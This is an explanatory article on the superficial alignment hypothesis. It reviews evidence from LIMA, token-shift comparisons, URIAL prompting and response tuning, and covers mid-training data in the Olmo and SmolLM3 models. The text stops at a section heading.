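# The superficial alignment hypothesis and mid-trained base models

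## The hypothesis and the stages of training

The superficial alignment hypothesis, named in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), is the claim that a large language model acquires nearly all its knowledge and skill in pretraining, and that the later training that turns it into an assistant mostly teaches it what form its answers should take. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of a huge body of text.

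"Alignment" here means making a model useful to the people who type requests into it. In AI safety, it means that a system does what people intend, and does it safely. To avoid confusion, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) uses "adapted" instead of "aligned", except in the hypothesis's name.

Developers now train models on instructions and worked reasoning during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final tuning stages. A finding that those final stages add little may therefore mean only that the model had already learned the same things in mid-training. If tuning is superficial, efforts to make assistants safe may have to start earlier in training.

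### Why a raw text model does not answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or chunks of words. As Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, explains, the model predicts the next token from the tokens before it, and repeating this step produces a whole passage. The probability of a text is therefore a product:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

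Training shows the model real text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability it gives to that text. The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. This objective does not reward the model for answering a question, truthfully or otherwise.

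In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT, a tuned version of its GPT-3 model, the default for its customers. The announcement, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), compares how the two models responded to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 produced more prompts, starting with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and continuing with similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT gave a thin answer, writing "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw," and adding that they sent the pictures back to earth for everyone to see.

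GPT-3's output makes sense as a guess about how a document continues. The prompt could easily be a line from a list of exercises, where the next line would be another exercise. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was guessing at a pattern as if the prompt were "text on a random webpage".

A more serious problem than ignored requests is that a base model can imitate wrong answers in its training text. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, point out that good textbooks print wrong answers on purpose and then explain the mistake. A model that has learned this pattern can follow the word "Answer:" with a wrong option and an explanation of why it is wrong, and still do well by its training objective. Chan and colleagues conclude that correct reasoning in such a model is a by-product of producing plausible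 text, and that its errors are poor evidence of what it cannot do. This makes the hypothesis harder to test, because testing it requires knowing what the model could do before tuning.

Some supposedly raw models do answer questions, though. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several models 500 competition mathematics questions with no surrounding prompt, and had another model judge whether each response answered the question or continued the text. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and the researchers call it a nearly pure base model. They suspect that Qwen's developers had already trained on questions joined to their answers.

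### From raw text to assistant

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its Olmo models together with their data and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), so outsiders can see each stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of mid-training, then 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. The stage-one checkpoint is the model after pretraining alone. The base model, which developers release or use as the start of post-training, is the model after all three stages. The larger Olmo 3 took about 56 days to train on 1,024 processors. Reaching the base model took roughly 47 of those days, including a day and a half of mid-training, and post-training took the other 9.

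Mid-training uses the same training process as pretraining, but with different data. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* describes a rerun of this stage on a small model, OLMo 2 1B. The rerun loaded the weights and the optimizer's state (the running averages that steer each update) from the end of pretraining, then continued training the model to predict tokens. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and written-out reasoning in mid-training to prepare their model for post-training.

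Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) note in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* that the term "mid-training" has no standard definition. They use it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically on more specialised data with general text still mixed in. People also disagree about whether it belongs to pretraining or post-training. Chan and colleagues treat it as the last part of pretraining, while the Interconnects newsletter essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* lists it among post-training techniques. The disagreement matters for the superficial alignment hypothesis because the hypothesis credits pretraining with nearly all of a model's knowledge and abilities.

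Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example prompts paired with the desired responses. For the Moon prompt, someone writes a short explanation suitable for a child. Developers put the prompt and response in a chat template, which uses special markers to show where the user's and assistant's turns begin. The model still predicts the next token, but training penalises only its errors on the response tokens. In the training text, the response after the assistant's marker always fulfils the request, so a helpful answer becomes the plausible continuation.

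Preference tuning trains a model on comparisons between answers. Suppose one answer about the Moon landing describes a rocket and footprints in the dust, and another is accurate but full of orbital mechanics. A person, or a model used in place of a person, picks the first. Training then raises the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. For InstructGPT, OpenAI instead trained a separate reward model to predict which output people would prefer, then used reinforcement learning to increase the predicted reward.

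Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs a task that a program can check, which rules out the Moon prompt. "What is 17 × 24?" will do. The model produces a group of attempts, and the program gives each a reward R of 1 if the final answer is 408 and 0 otherwise. In a widely used algorithm, GRPO, the weight of attempt i in the update is its advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

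If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight fail, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning cannot improve a model that never samples a correct answer.

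*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) gives the sequence for OLMo 2 1B, whose pretraining covered about 4 trillion tokens:

| Stage | Starts from | Trains on | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | Stage-one checkpoint | Selected text | Predict the next token |
| Supervised fine-tuning | End of mid-training | Prompts with desired responses | Predict the assistant's tokens only |
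| Preference tuning | Fine-tuned model | Preferred and rejected responses | Favour the preferred response |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, two rounds | Preference-tuned model | Mathematics and checkable instructions, then mathematics alone | Favour attempts that pass the check |

### The wording of the claim

The idea is older than its name. OpenAI suggested in the InstructGPT announcement that tuning "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. Its reason was that tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, which left little room to teach anything new. That argument depends on the relative size of the two stages, which has since changed. Post-training took about a sixth of the elapsed time for Olmo 3, though repeated runs with different settings account for part of that.

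Zhou and colleagues put forward the hypothesis alongside an experiment in which they tuned a model on just 1,000 examples. They wrote that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". Alignment, they went on, teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". The definition and the corollary they attached to it contain four claims:

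1. A model's knowledge comes almost entirely from pretraining.
2. Its capabilities do too.
3. Tuning teaches the model which formats to use with users.
4. If so, a small set of examples is enough to tune a pretrained model.

A pretrained model assigns probability to every sort of document, including lists of exercises, forum arguments, encyclopedia entries and explanations for children. Each sort is a subdistribution of the model's whole distribution. According to the hypothesis, tuning steers the model towards the subdistribution in which a helpful reply follows a request. GPT-3 could presumably have written something about astronauts for a six-year-old, but it was drawing on the wrong subdistribution.

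Claim 1 can hold while claim 2 fails, since a model might get its facts from pretraining and still learn to reason in post-training. The corollary is that a few examples should suffice if tuning is superficial. Success with a few examples doesn't show that tuning is superficial, though, because a few examples might also be enough to teach something new. The hypothesis also doesn't quantify "almost entirely", so no particular amount of learning in post-training would refute it.

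### Knowledge, capabilities and format

Zhou and colleagues don't define these three words, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues trace two kinds of confusion to this. Supporters cite small datasets, small changes in the weights, or prompts that change no weights, and it isn't obvious that these are all evidence for the same claim. Critics read the hypothesis as a prediction that performance should level off after very little tuning, and reject it when performance keeps rising. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), for example, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx paraphrase it as a claim about "style and format" and judge it an over-simplification at best. Each of the three words is hard to apply to at least one fairly ordinary case.

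Whether a model gets its knowledge from pretraining can depend on what counts as knowledge. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and trained small models from scratch on their biographies, which gave details such as birth date, birth city and employer. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. When each person had a single biography in a fixed format, the models could memorise the text and still fail nearly all the questions, regardless of model size or fine-tuning settings. Varying the wording of each biography largely fixed this, as did mixing the questions about the first half into pretraining, which raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%. The models pretrained on single biographies could complete a sentence about when someone was born. If that counts as knowledge, pretraining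 supplied it and fine-tuning failed to make it usable for answering questions. But if a model must be able to answer questions to count as knowing something, this pretraining never supplied the knowledge.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found no well-defined notion of knowledge for language models in the literature, so they proposed measuring it by how often a model ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one. They trained a simple classifier to rank answers using the model's internal activity. For 9% of about 1,700 questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had failed to produce it in 1,000 tries. The models had already been through post-training. One can object that some of the classifier's success came from its own training rather than from the model's knowledge. Even so, how much a model appears to know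 depends on how its knowledge is measured.

A model's measured capability can depend heavily on the prompt. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 500 competition problems with four prompts, leaving its weights unchanged. It scored 69.0% with the bare question, 61.6% with four worked examples before the question, 50.6% with Qwen's own chat template, and 0.0% with the template DeepSeek used for its R1-Zero reasoning model. Tuning that raised the score under DeepSeek's template from 0% to 69% would add no capability if capability means the best performance any prompt can elicit, but it would add all of it if capability means performance with the template people use in practice. Liu, Chen and colleagues describe a mismatched template as destroying reasoning ability that reinforcement learning then rebuilds, which suggests that some apparent gains restore ability the model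 already had.

The format of an answer can also affect whether it is correct. A model can answer "What is 17 × 24?" at once, or it can first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then add them. The model predicts each token from the text so far, including what it has already written, so writing out the steps replaces one hard prediction with several easy ones, and more answers come out right. Zhou and colleagues wrote many of their sample answers in a uniform format, acknowledging the question and then answering it. They noticed that this consistency generally improved performance, and guessed that it helped the model form a chain of thought.

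A defender of the hypothesis can say that the model could already do each small step, and that tuning only taught it to write the steps out. That is a fair description of 17 × 24, but it is less convincing for a long competition problem, where most of the difficulty is choosing which step to write next. The Interconnects essay sides with the critics on this point. It describes style as operating on top of behaviour, gives the long chain of thought as its example, and calls the effect of such training on performance "far from 'superficial'".

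## The original evidence from small datasets and prompts

The early evidence for the hypothesis came mostly from seeing how little it takes to turn a base model into an assistant. During 2023 and 2024, researchers did this with a thousand written examples, then with three examples in a prompt, and then with a short list of rules that don't mention instructions.

### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta with 65 billion weights, on 1,000 prompts with responses, about 750,000 tokens in all. They used no preference tuning or reinforcement learning. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, supplied 400 of the examples, and wikiHow articles another 200. The rest were 150 stories and poems from a Reddit writing forum, 50 standard language tasks such as summarising, and 200 prompts that the researchers collected and answered themselves.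 They wanted varied questions answered in the uniform voice of a helpful assistant, so they dropped forum answers that were very short, referred to other answers or used the first person.

The tuned model, called LIMA, and five other models then answered 300 new prompts. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with each other model's and picked the better one or called a tie. LIMA's answer won or tied in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard, and 65% with DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves, calling half of them excellent and failing 12% for not doing what the prompt asked.

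This is impressive for a thousand examples, but most of the comparisons don't isolate the effect of tuning, because the rival models also had different base models. Only Alpaca 65B shared LIMA's base model, and people tended to prefer LIMA even though Alpaca was tuned on 52,000 examples. A language model wrote Alpaca's examples, though, so the result mostly shows that a few carefully prepared examples can beat many model-written ones. It doesn't show whether 52,000 carefully prepared examples would have beaten both.

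Zhou and colleagues tested this by tuning a smaller LLaMA model on several datasets and having ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6. With 2,000 Stack Exchange examples, filtering for quality and style raised the grade by 0.5 points. Stack Exchange examples also led to higher grades than wikiHow examples, where every prompt is a how-to question. The researchers attributed this to the greater diversity of Stack Exchange prompts, but acknowledged that the two sites differ in other ways. Using up to 16 times as many filtered Stack Exchange examples made no difference to the grade.

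The hypothesis predicts this plateau, at least for helpfulness as ChatGPT judges it. Mathematics scores behave differently, which critics have emphasized.

LIMA's training examples each had one question and one answer, and in 6 of 10 test conversations the model stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. After the researchers retrained it with 30 dialogues added, the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. In a similar trial, adding six examples with formatting requirements enabled LIMA to write a marketing plan with all the sections the prompt listed, although none of the six was a marketing plan.

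Most of LIMA's ability to converse must have been in LLaMA already, which is how Zhou and colleagues read the result. Thirty dialogues are too few to teach conversation from scratch, and even without them LIMA's replies referred back to earlier parts of the exchange. The sample is small (ten conversations, which the researchers graded themselves), but the effect is large enough that this hardly matters.

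### Comparing two models token by token

A small dataset is indirect evidence, since it shows only that tuning can be cheap. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the places in an answer where tuning changes what the model writes. Their method has three steps:

1. Give the tuned model a question and let it write a whole answer, always taking its most probable token.
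2. At each position, give the base model the question and the tuned model's answer up to that point, and have it rank every possible next token.
3. Record the rank η of the token that the tuned model chose. If η = 1, the position is "unshifted". If η is 2 or 3, it is "marginal". If η is greater than 3, it is "shifted", meaning that the base model would have been unlikely to write that token.

Across 1,000 questions, Llama-2-7B ranked 77.7% of its chat version's tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The remaining 7.8% counted as shifted. In this and two other pairs of 7B models, the most frequently shifted tokens were words like "However", "Here" and "cannot". Openers such as "Thank" and "Hello" were also common. In the researchers' worked example, about the Chihuahua, the facts were at unshifted positions.

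Their demonstration includes the question of who created Superman. The tuned model opens with "Thank you for asking!", names Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster, and goes on to describe them as "two American comic book artists and writers". After the word "book", the two models gave these probabilities to the next token:

| Next token | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| writers | 58% | 45% |
| cre (as in "creators") | 16% | 3% |
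| artists | 13% | 48% |
| authors | 6% | 3% |

The tuned model picked "artists", which the base model ranked third, so the position counts as marginal. The choice doesn't matter, because "writers and artists" would have worked just as well.

It is easy to invent a case where a good deal hangs on one token. Suppose someone asks whether 51 is a prime number, and the tuned model replies "No, 51 is 3 × 17." The ranks below are made up, but not implausible:

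| Answer so far | Tuned model's next token | Rank under the base model | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | No | 4 | Shifted |
| No | , | 1 | Unshifted |
| No, | 51 | 1 | Unshifted |
| No, 51 | is | 1 | Unshifted |
| No, 51 is | 3 | 2 | Marginal |
| No, 51 is 3 | × | 1 | Unshifted |
| No, 51 is 3 × | 17 | 1 | Unshifted |
| No, 51 is 3 × 17 | . | 1 | Unshifted |

Here 75% of the tokens are unshifted and 87.5% are in the top three, close to the averages for Llama-2, but the one shifted token is the answer, "No". On its own, this base model would have started with "Yes" and might then have explained why 51 is prime. It ranks the later tokens highly only because the method has already put "No" in its context.

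So a few shifted tokens can decide the content of an answer. Lin and colleagues' partial reply is that the tokens that shifted in their data were mostly stylistic. But their evidence is lists of the most frequently shifted tokens, which will always rank "However" above a name or a number that shifted once. Some of the listed words also affect more than style, such as "cannot", which can be the difference between helping and refusing.

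The percentages also look less reassuring over a whole answer. If 22.3% of tokens differ from the base model's first choice, a base model that always takes its first choice will diverge from the tuned model's answer after four or five tokens on average, and then continue with a different text. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) make a related point about chess in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. A weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which of the other 5% to change, and how, could be very complicated.

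*Nudging* (2024), a method for steering base models, applies a similar token comparison to Llama-2-70B, Gemma-2-27B and OLMo-7B. It finds that base and tuned models disagree mostly where the base model is unsure of its next token, which suggests that, for language, it is fairly easy to identify which tokens to change. One can therefore let the base model write and insert a tuned model's token whenever the base model's confidence drops, but this still requires a tuned model to choose the replacements.

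Lin and colleagues also found that the two models converge as an answer goes on. Soon after the fifth token, the tuned model's choice is on average among the base model's top five. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) attributes this to context, with the missing tuning mattering less as the base model has more text to work from. This supports the hypothesis in one way, since the base model can continue a good answer once it has the beginning of one. It also means that the early tokens, where tuning has the most effect, strongly influence the rest of the answer.

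Similar numbers have been used to support opposite conclusions. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the method to models trained for mathematical reasoning. After one of the two kinds of training it compares, 78.9% of positions were unshifted and 5.5% were shifted, almost the same as for Llama-2's chat version. Lin and colleagues took 77.7% unshifted as a sign that tuning changes little, while *The Imitation Game* reports "only 78.9%" as a sign that it changes a lot. The share of shifted tokens can't show which conclusion is right without some measure of how much each shift affects the answer.

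### Three examples in a prompt

If a base model needs only a little guidance to behave as an assistant, a prompt might be enough. In-context alignment means providing that guidance in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Lin and colleagues' version, URIAL, starts with a description of a helpful and honest assistant, followed by three questions with answers. The questions ask for common types of renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and how best to torture a friend who stole money. The sample answer to the last question declines to help. The whole prompt is 1,011 tokens long and stays the same for every user.

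The researchers rewrote the sample answers in the manner of ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, a numbered list where one fits and a closing remark. They then tested the prompt on 1,000 instructions. GPT-4 scored 800 of the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, factual accuracy and depth, and ChatGPT scored the other 200 for safety. The averages were:

| Base model | Plain template, no examples | URIAL prompt | Tuned version |
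|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

For the two stronger base models, the URIAL prompt beat the developers' own tuning. Human judges compared 100 pairs of answers and called 71% of the Mistral pairs and 75% of the Llama-2-70B pairs ties, but they leaned towards URIAL in the rest. On Llama-2-7B, Lin and colleagues also tried fetching similar examples for each question from a store of 800,000 examples, but this method scored only 3.72. They concluded that well-styled examples matter more than relevant ones, although URIAL also includes a description of the assistant, which the other method lacks.

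One reason for caution is that OpenAI's models did the scoring, and the prompt imitates the style of an OpenAI model. That can't fully explain the results, since Mistral-7B also scored higher for factual accuracy with the prompt (4.50) than after tuning (4.29). When asked whether Facebook had changed its name, the base model with the prompt correctly answered that the company was now Meta, while the tuned version denied that the name had changed. In this case, tuning seems to have damaged knowledge that the base model had. Lin and colleagues think that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need tuning.

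### Stronger models and second questions

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on more base models, including the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI let the researchers use. The paper used MT-Bench, a standard test in which each question has a follow-up and GPT-4 scores each answer out of 10.

| Base model | URIAL, average | Tuned version, average | URIAL, second turn | Tuned version, second turn |
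|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 6.67 | 6.85 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.11 | 7.20 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 6.40 | 8.74 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4-Base | 6.50 | 8.99 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The prompt falls only slightly short on Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Llama-2-70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used, but it falls more than two points short on the newer and stronger models. Llama-3-70B with the prompt scores below its weaker predecessor, Llama-2-70B.

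Follow-up questions account for about three quarters of the gap for Llama-3-70B and four fifths for GPT-4. URIAL's examples contain no follow-ups, so Zhao and colleagues extended each one with a second question and answer. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the tuned version's 7.73. As with LIMA's 30 dialogues, the base model could do more than it had shown with the first set of examples. On first questions alone, Llama-3-70B still scores lower with the prompt (7.71) than after tuning (8.96).

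How much this hurts the hypothesis depends on whether a prompt is a fair test of what a base model can do. It may well not be, because a prompt can fail to bring out abilities that a modest amount of fine-tuning does. Zhao and colleagues gave the same examples to base models as prompts and as fine-tuning data. With up to 50 examples, the two methods did about equally well on Mistral-7B-v0.2 when answering the first question in a conversation. Prompting stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples, while fine-tuning kept improving up to 4,000 and came close to the developer's own tuned model. Fine-tuning also improved answers to follow-up questions, even though the training examples had none. Longer prompts made those answers worse.

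The steady gains up to 4,000 examples fit badly with the plateau that Zhou and colleagues reported. The two experiments used different examples, base models and grading, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

Zhao and colleagues also found that a good part of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings rather than its prompt. Lin and colleagues had always taken the model's most probable token and penalised repetition. With those settings and no examples, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first questions, against 7.00 with URIAL. The base model did much worse when it sampled tokens more randomly, while the tuned model did about equally well either way. So part of what tuning provides is reliability, since the base model's most likely answer was often decent but it also gave a lot of probability to bad ones.

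In another experiment, they took the prompt apart. These are the first-question scores for Mistral-7B-v0.2 with different versions of URIAL's three examples:

| Examples in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.52 |
| Questions and correct answers | 6.99 |
| Answers only | 6.94 |
| Questions only | 5.90 |
| Each question with another question's answer | 5.04 |

The answers accounted for nearly all of the effect. Showing the base model which question went with which answer was apparently unnecessary, although pairing them wrongly made a difference.

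### Training on answers without questions

Hewitt and colleagues found that the same holds for fine-tuning. Ordinary instruction tuning minimises −log p(response | instruction) over the training examples. In what they call response tuning, they replaced every instruction with an empty string and minimised −log p(response | nothing), so the model was trained on a thousand good answers without the instructions that went with them.

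They did this to Llama-2-7B with the LIMA examples and compared the result with the same model after ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark where a language model picks the better of two answers, the response-tuned model won 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untuned base model won 2.4% of the time. OLMo-7B gave similar results (43.7% with response tuning and 4.7% without).

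A model might still learn to pair questions with answers, because many answers start by restating the question. Hewitt and colleagues found 99 such answers among 1,030, had GPT-4 rewrite them, and got the same result on OLMo-7B. They also replaced the "user" and "assistant" markers with the letters A and B, in case those words were prompting the model to respond to instructions, and the win rate fell only to 41.8%.

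Their explanation is that the base model can already match answers to questions, but gives all good answers too little probability to write them. As with the Moon prompt, the most likely continuation of "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" may be another request. But among answers, the base model might rank a tiramisu recipe above an essay on carbon offsets. Raising the probability of answers in general would then be enough to make the recipe the most likely continuation.

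To test this, Hewitt and colleagues checked how often

p(response | instruction) > p(response′ | instruction)

where response′ is a good answer to some other, randomly chosen instruction. A model that ignored the instruction would pass about half the time. Llama-2-7B passed 80.4% of the time before tuning and 77.4% after it, and OLMo-7B passed 74.5% and 74.3%. By this measure, instruction tuning taught the models nothing about which answer belongs to which question. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the hypothesis from this period, because it examines the base model directly, without relying on how cheap the tuning was.

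An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, came up with response tuning independently and tested it more widely, on four base models and three datasets. Three students rated answers to 805 instructions. For Llama-3.1-8B tuned on LIMA's examples, they accepted 87% of answers after response tuning and 93% after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with about 5% from the base model. Training on 1,000 news passages also worked to some extent, though GPT-4o had first rewritten the passages in a friendly, conversational tone.

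Including the instructions in training still helped. An and colleagues used a test that splits each request into separate requirements, and the response-tuned Llama met 69% of them, compared with 77% after ordinary fine-tuning. One prompt asked for exam questions followed by keywords in brackets, separated by semicolons. The response-tuned model put the keywords first and separated them with commas. It got the format wrong, although format is the one thing that tuning should teach under the hypothesis.

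So far one might think that tuning teaches a model what good answers look like. Hewitt and colleagues then showed that even this isn't necessary, by fine-tuning on a single narrow task and testing on general instructions:

| Fine-tuning data | Win rate, Llama-2-7B | Win rate, OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
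| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

When the researchers asked the model trained on 571 poems how the US states got their names, it wrote an ordinary prose paragraph about geographical features and early settlers. The mathematics model also answered general questions in prose, but it tended to end its answers with four hash signs and a number, as its training examples did. Only the chess model kept to its training format, answering nearly everything with chess moves.

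Finally, they dropped training altogether and wrote three rules by hand. The rules give each possible next token w a score r, which multiplies its probability under the base model:

p(w | text so far) ∝ p_base(w | text so far) · exp(r(w))

The first rule steadily raises the score of the end-of-text token, adding 15 points over 250 tokens. After 125 tokens it has added 7.5 points, which makes the odds of stopping at that point about 1,800 times higher. Another rule subtracts 1.5 points from every token already used in the answer. The last rule changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts throughout the answer. For example, it adds one point to exclamation marks and list symbols and subtracts five from "I", which the base model often used to begin a mistaken refusal.

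The three rules don't depend on what the user asked, yet Llama-2-7B with them won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as the best narrow tuning. Removing any one rule cut the win rate to between 10% and 16%. This partly answers the chess analogy, since the needed change is simple enough to write down. But Hewitt and colleagues chose the rules and weights by testing the model on a separate set of questions, so the rules reflect some of their own judgement about what a good assistant does.

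A win rate of 24% is also far from what a good assistant would achieve. The researchers print three sample answers and think only one, on how to play kickball, answers the question well. The opponent in all these comparisons was a 7B model tuned on about a thousand examples, a modest standard even in 2024. The results explain how a base model starts to follow instructions, but they give much less information about the remaining gap to the best tuned models. Zhao and colleagues' results for GPT-4 suggest that this gap is considerable.

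### What made the base models ready

If 30 dialogues or three crude rules can change a model's behaviour this much, it seems safe to conclude that the base model was already close to an assistant before tuning. But this doesn't show that pretraining made it so, as the hypothesis claims.

Pretraining on ordinary web text could have given base models the ability to respond to instructions. An and colleagues point out that training corpora commonly include Stack Exchange, which has millions of questions with answers attached, and Zhou and colleagues took 400 of their 1,000 examples from the same site. Developers could also have added instruction data before post-training. Hewitt and colleagues say that this would make their results less surprising, so they included OLMo-7B, whose developers had not intentionally added any instruction data.

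The similar results for OLMo-7B are good evidence that a base model can learn to match answers to questions without such data. An and colleagues got a weaker but comparable result on the same model, a 37% win rate for response tuning. The training data for their other models is secret, but they argue that pretraining probably didn't include chats in their template, because the base models answered poorly. That doesn't rule out instructions in some other format.

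These experiments would give the same results if the base model's training data had included instruction data. A base model trained on a million worked answers would also need only a few examples, rank the right response first, and agree with its tuned version on most tokens. Finding out what prepared the model to do this requires examining its training data.

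## What base models contain after mid-training

Most developers keep their training data secret, but a few publish it. Their records show that a base model may now train on millions of instructions with responses and billions of tokens of worked reasoning before post-training begins.

### What counts as mid-training

Mid-training, as Liu and colleagues use the term, covers any phase between pretraining and post-training. Its dataset D is usually of intermediate size:

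|D_pre| > |D_mid| > |D_post|

Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, describe mid-training data as a blend of good general text with questions and answers, instructions, mathematics and code. They also found that developers use "mid-training" to mean different things. It meant adding more languages and longer documents for Microsoft's phi-3.5, a controlled shift in the data mix for Yi-Lightning, and a change of data combined with a falling learning rate for OLMo 2.

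The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights. Developers lower it towards the end of training so that the model settles, which they call annealing. They often save their best data for this period, so *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes OLMo 2's mid-training as an "annealing stage". But a developer can anneal a model on any data. For example, to test a new dataset with little compute, Ettinger and colleagues anneal one copy of a model on 5 billion tokens of that dataset plus 5 billion of web text, and another copy on 10 billion tokens of web text alone.

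Continued pretraining usually means training a finished model further on a single domain, such as medical papers. Liu and colleagues treat it as the limiting case of mid-training, in which the share of general text falls to zero. Tu and colleagues say that it does not reuse the original run's optimizer state, whereas mid-training continues from where pretraining left off. Keeping some general text protects the model's other abilities. For Llama 3, for example, Meta gave new datasets a weight of 30% and its usual pretraining mix 70%.

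The difference from supervised fine-tuning is smaller than it looks. Fine-tuning penalises errors on the response only, while mid-training penalises errors on every token. For a document that consists of an instruction and its response, the mid-training loss splits into two parts:

−log p(instruction, response) = −log p(instruction) − log p(response | instruction)

The last term is the full supervised fine-tuning loss. If the document contains the question "What is 17 × 24?" followed by a worked answer, mid-training teaches the model to answer the question, just as fine-tuning would, and also to write such questions.

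In practice the stages still differ. Fine-tuning normally uses a chat template and trains almost entirely on instructions, while mid-training mixes them with a lot of other text. But Tu and colleagues cite work in which instruction data made up only about 1% of the samples, and the model then needed much less fine-tuning.

### How much data each stage uses

Vergara-Browne and colleagues collected the developers' token counts for SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, and for Olmo 3 7B. They count training on long documents as mid-training. *OLMoTrace* (2025), a paper on a tool for searching training data, gives the sizes of the datasets behind OLMo 2 32B.

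| Model | Pretraining | Mid-training | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 8 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 37.5 billion |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.93 trillion | 150 billion | 45 billion |
| OLMo 2 32B (dataset sizes) | 4.6 trillion | 34 billion | 1.6 billion |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. The OLMo 2 figures leave out any mid-training source that was already in the pretraining data, and they don't count repeated passes over the same text. The post-training figure for SmolLM3 also counts each token once. Mid-training was 40% as large as pretraining for SmolLM3 and 2.5% as large for Olmo 3 7B, so mid-training can be anything from a brief addition to a large part of the run. All three models were trained on more data in mid-training than in post-training.

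Developers also divide the training stages differently. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* describes a "three-stage pretraining approach" on about 11 trillion tokens, which includes most of what Vergara-Browne and colleagues count as mid-training, apart from the training on long documents. Hugging Face's model card, *SmolLM3 3B*, uses "midtraining" for training on 140 billion tokens of reasoning data, which it lists under post-training. That is nearly four times the 37.5 billion unique tokens in the table, so the model presumably trained on the same reasoning data several times.

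The card also lists reasoning data as part of pretraining, so SmolLM3's base model has seen some. But Hugging Face does what it calls midtraining after producing the base model, while the Allen Institute does it before. Comparing the "base" and "post-trained" versions therefore includes the effect of midtraining for SmolLM3 but not for the Allen Institute's model.

### The instructions and reasoning in Olmo 3

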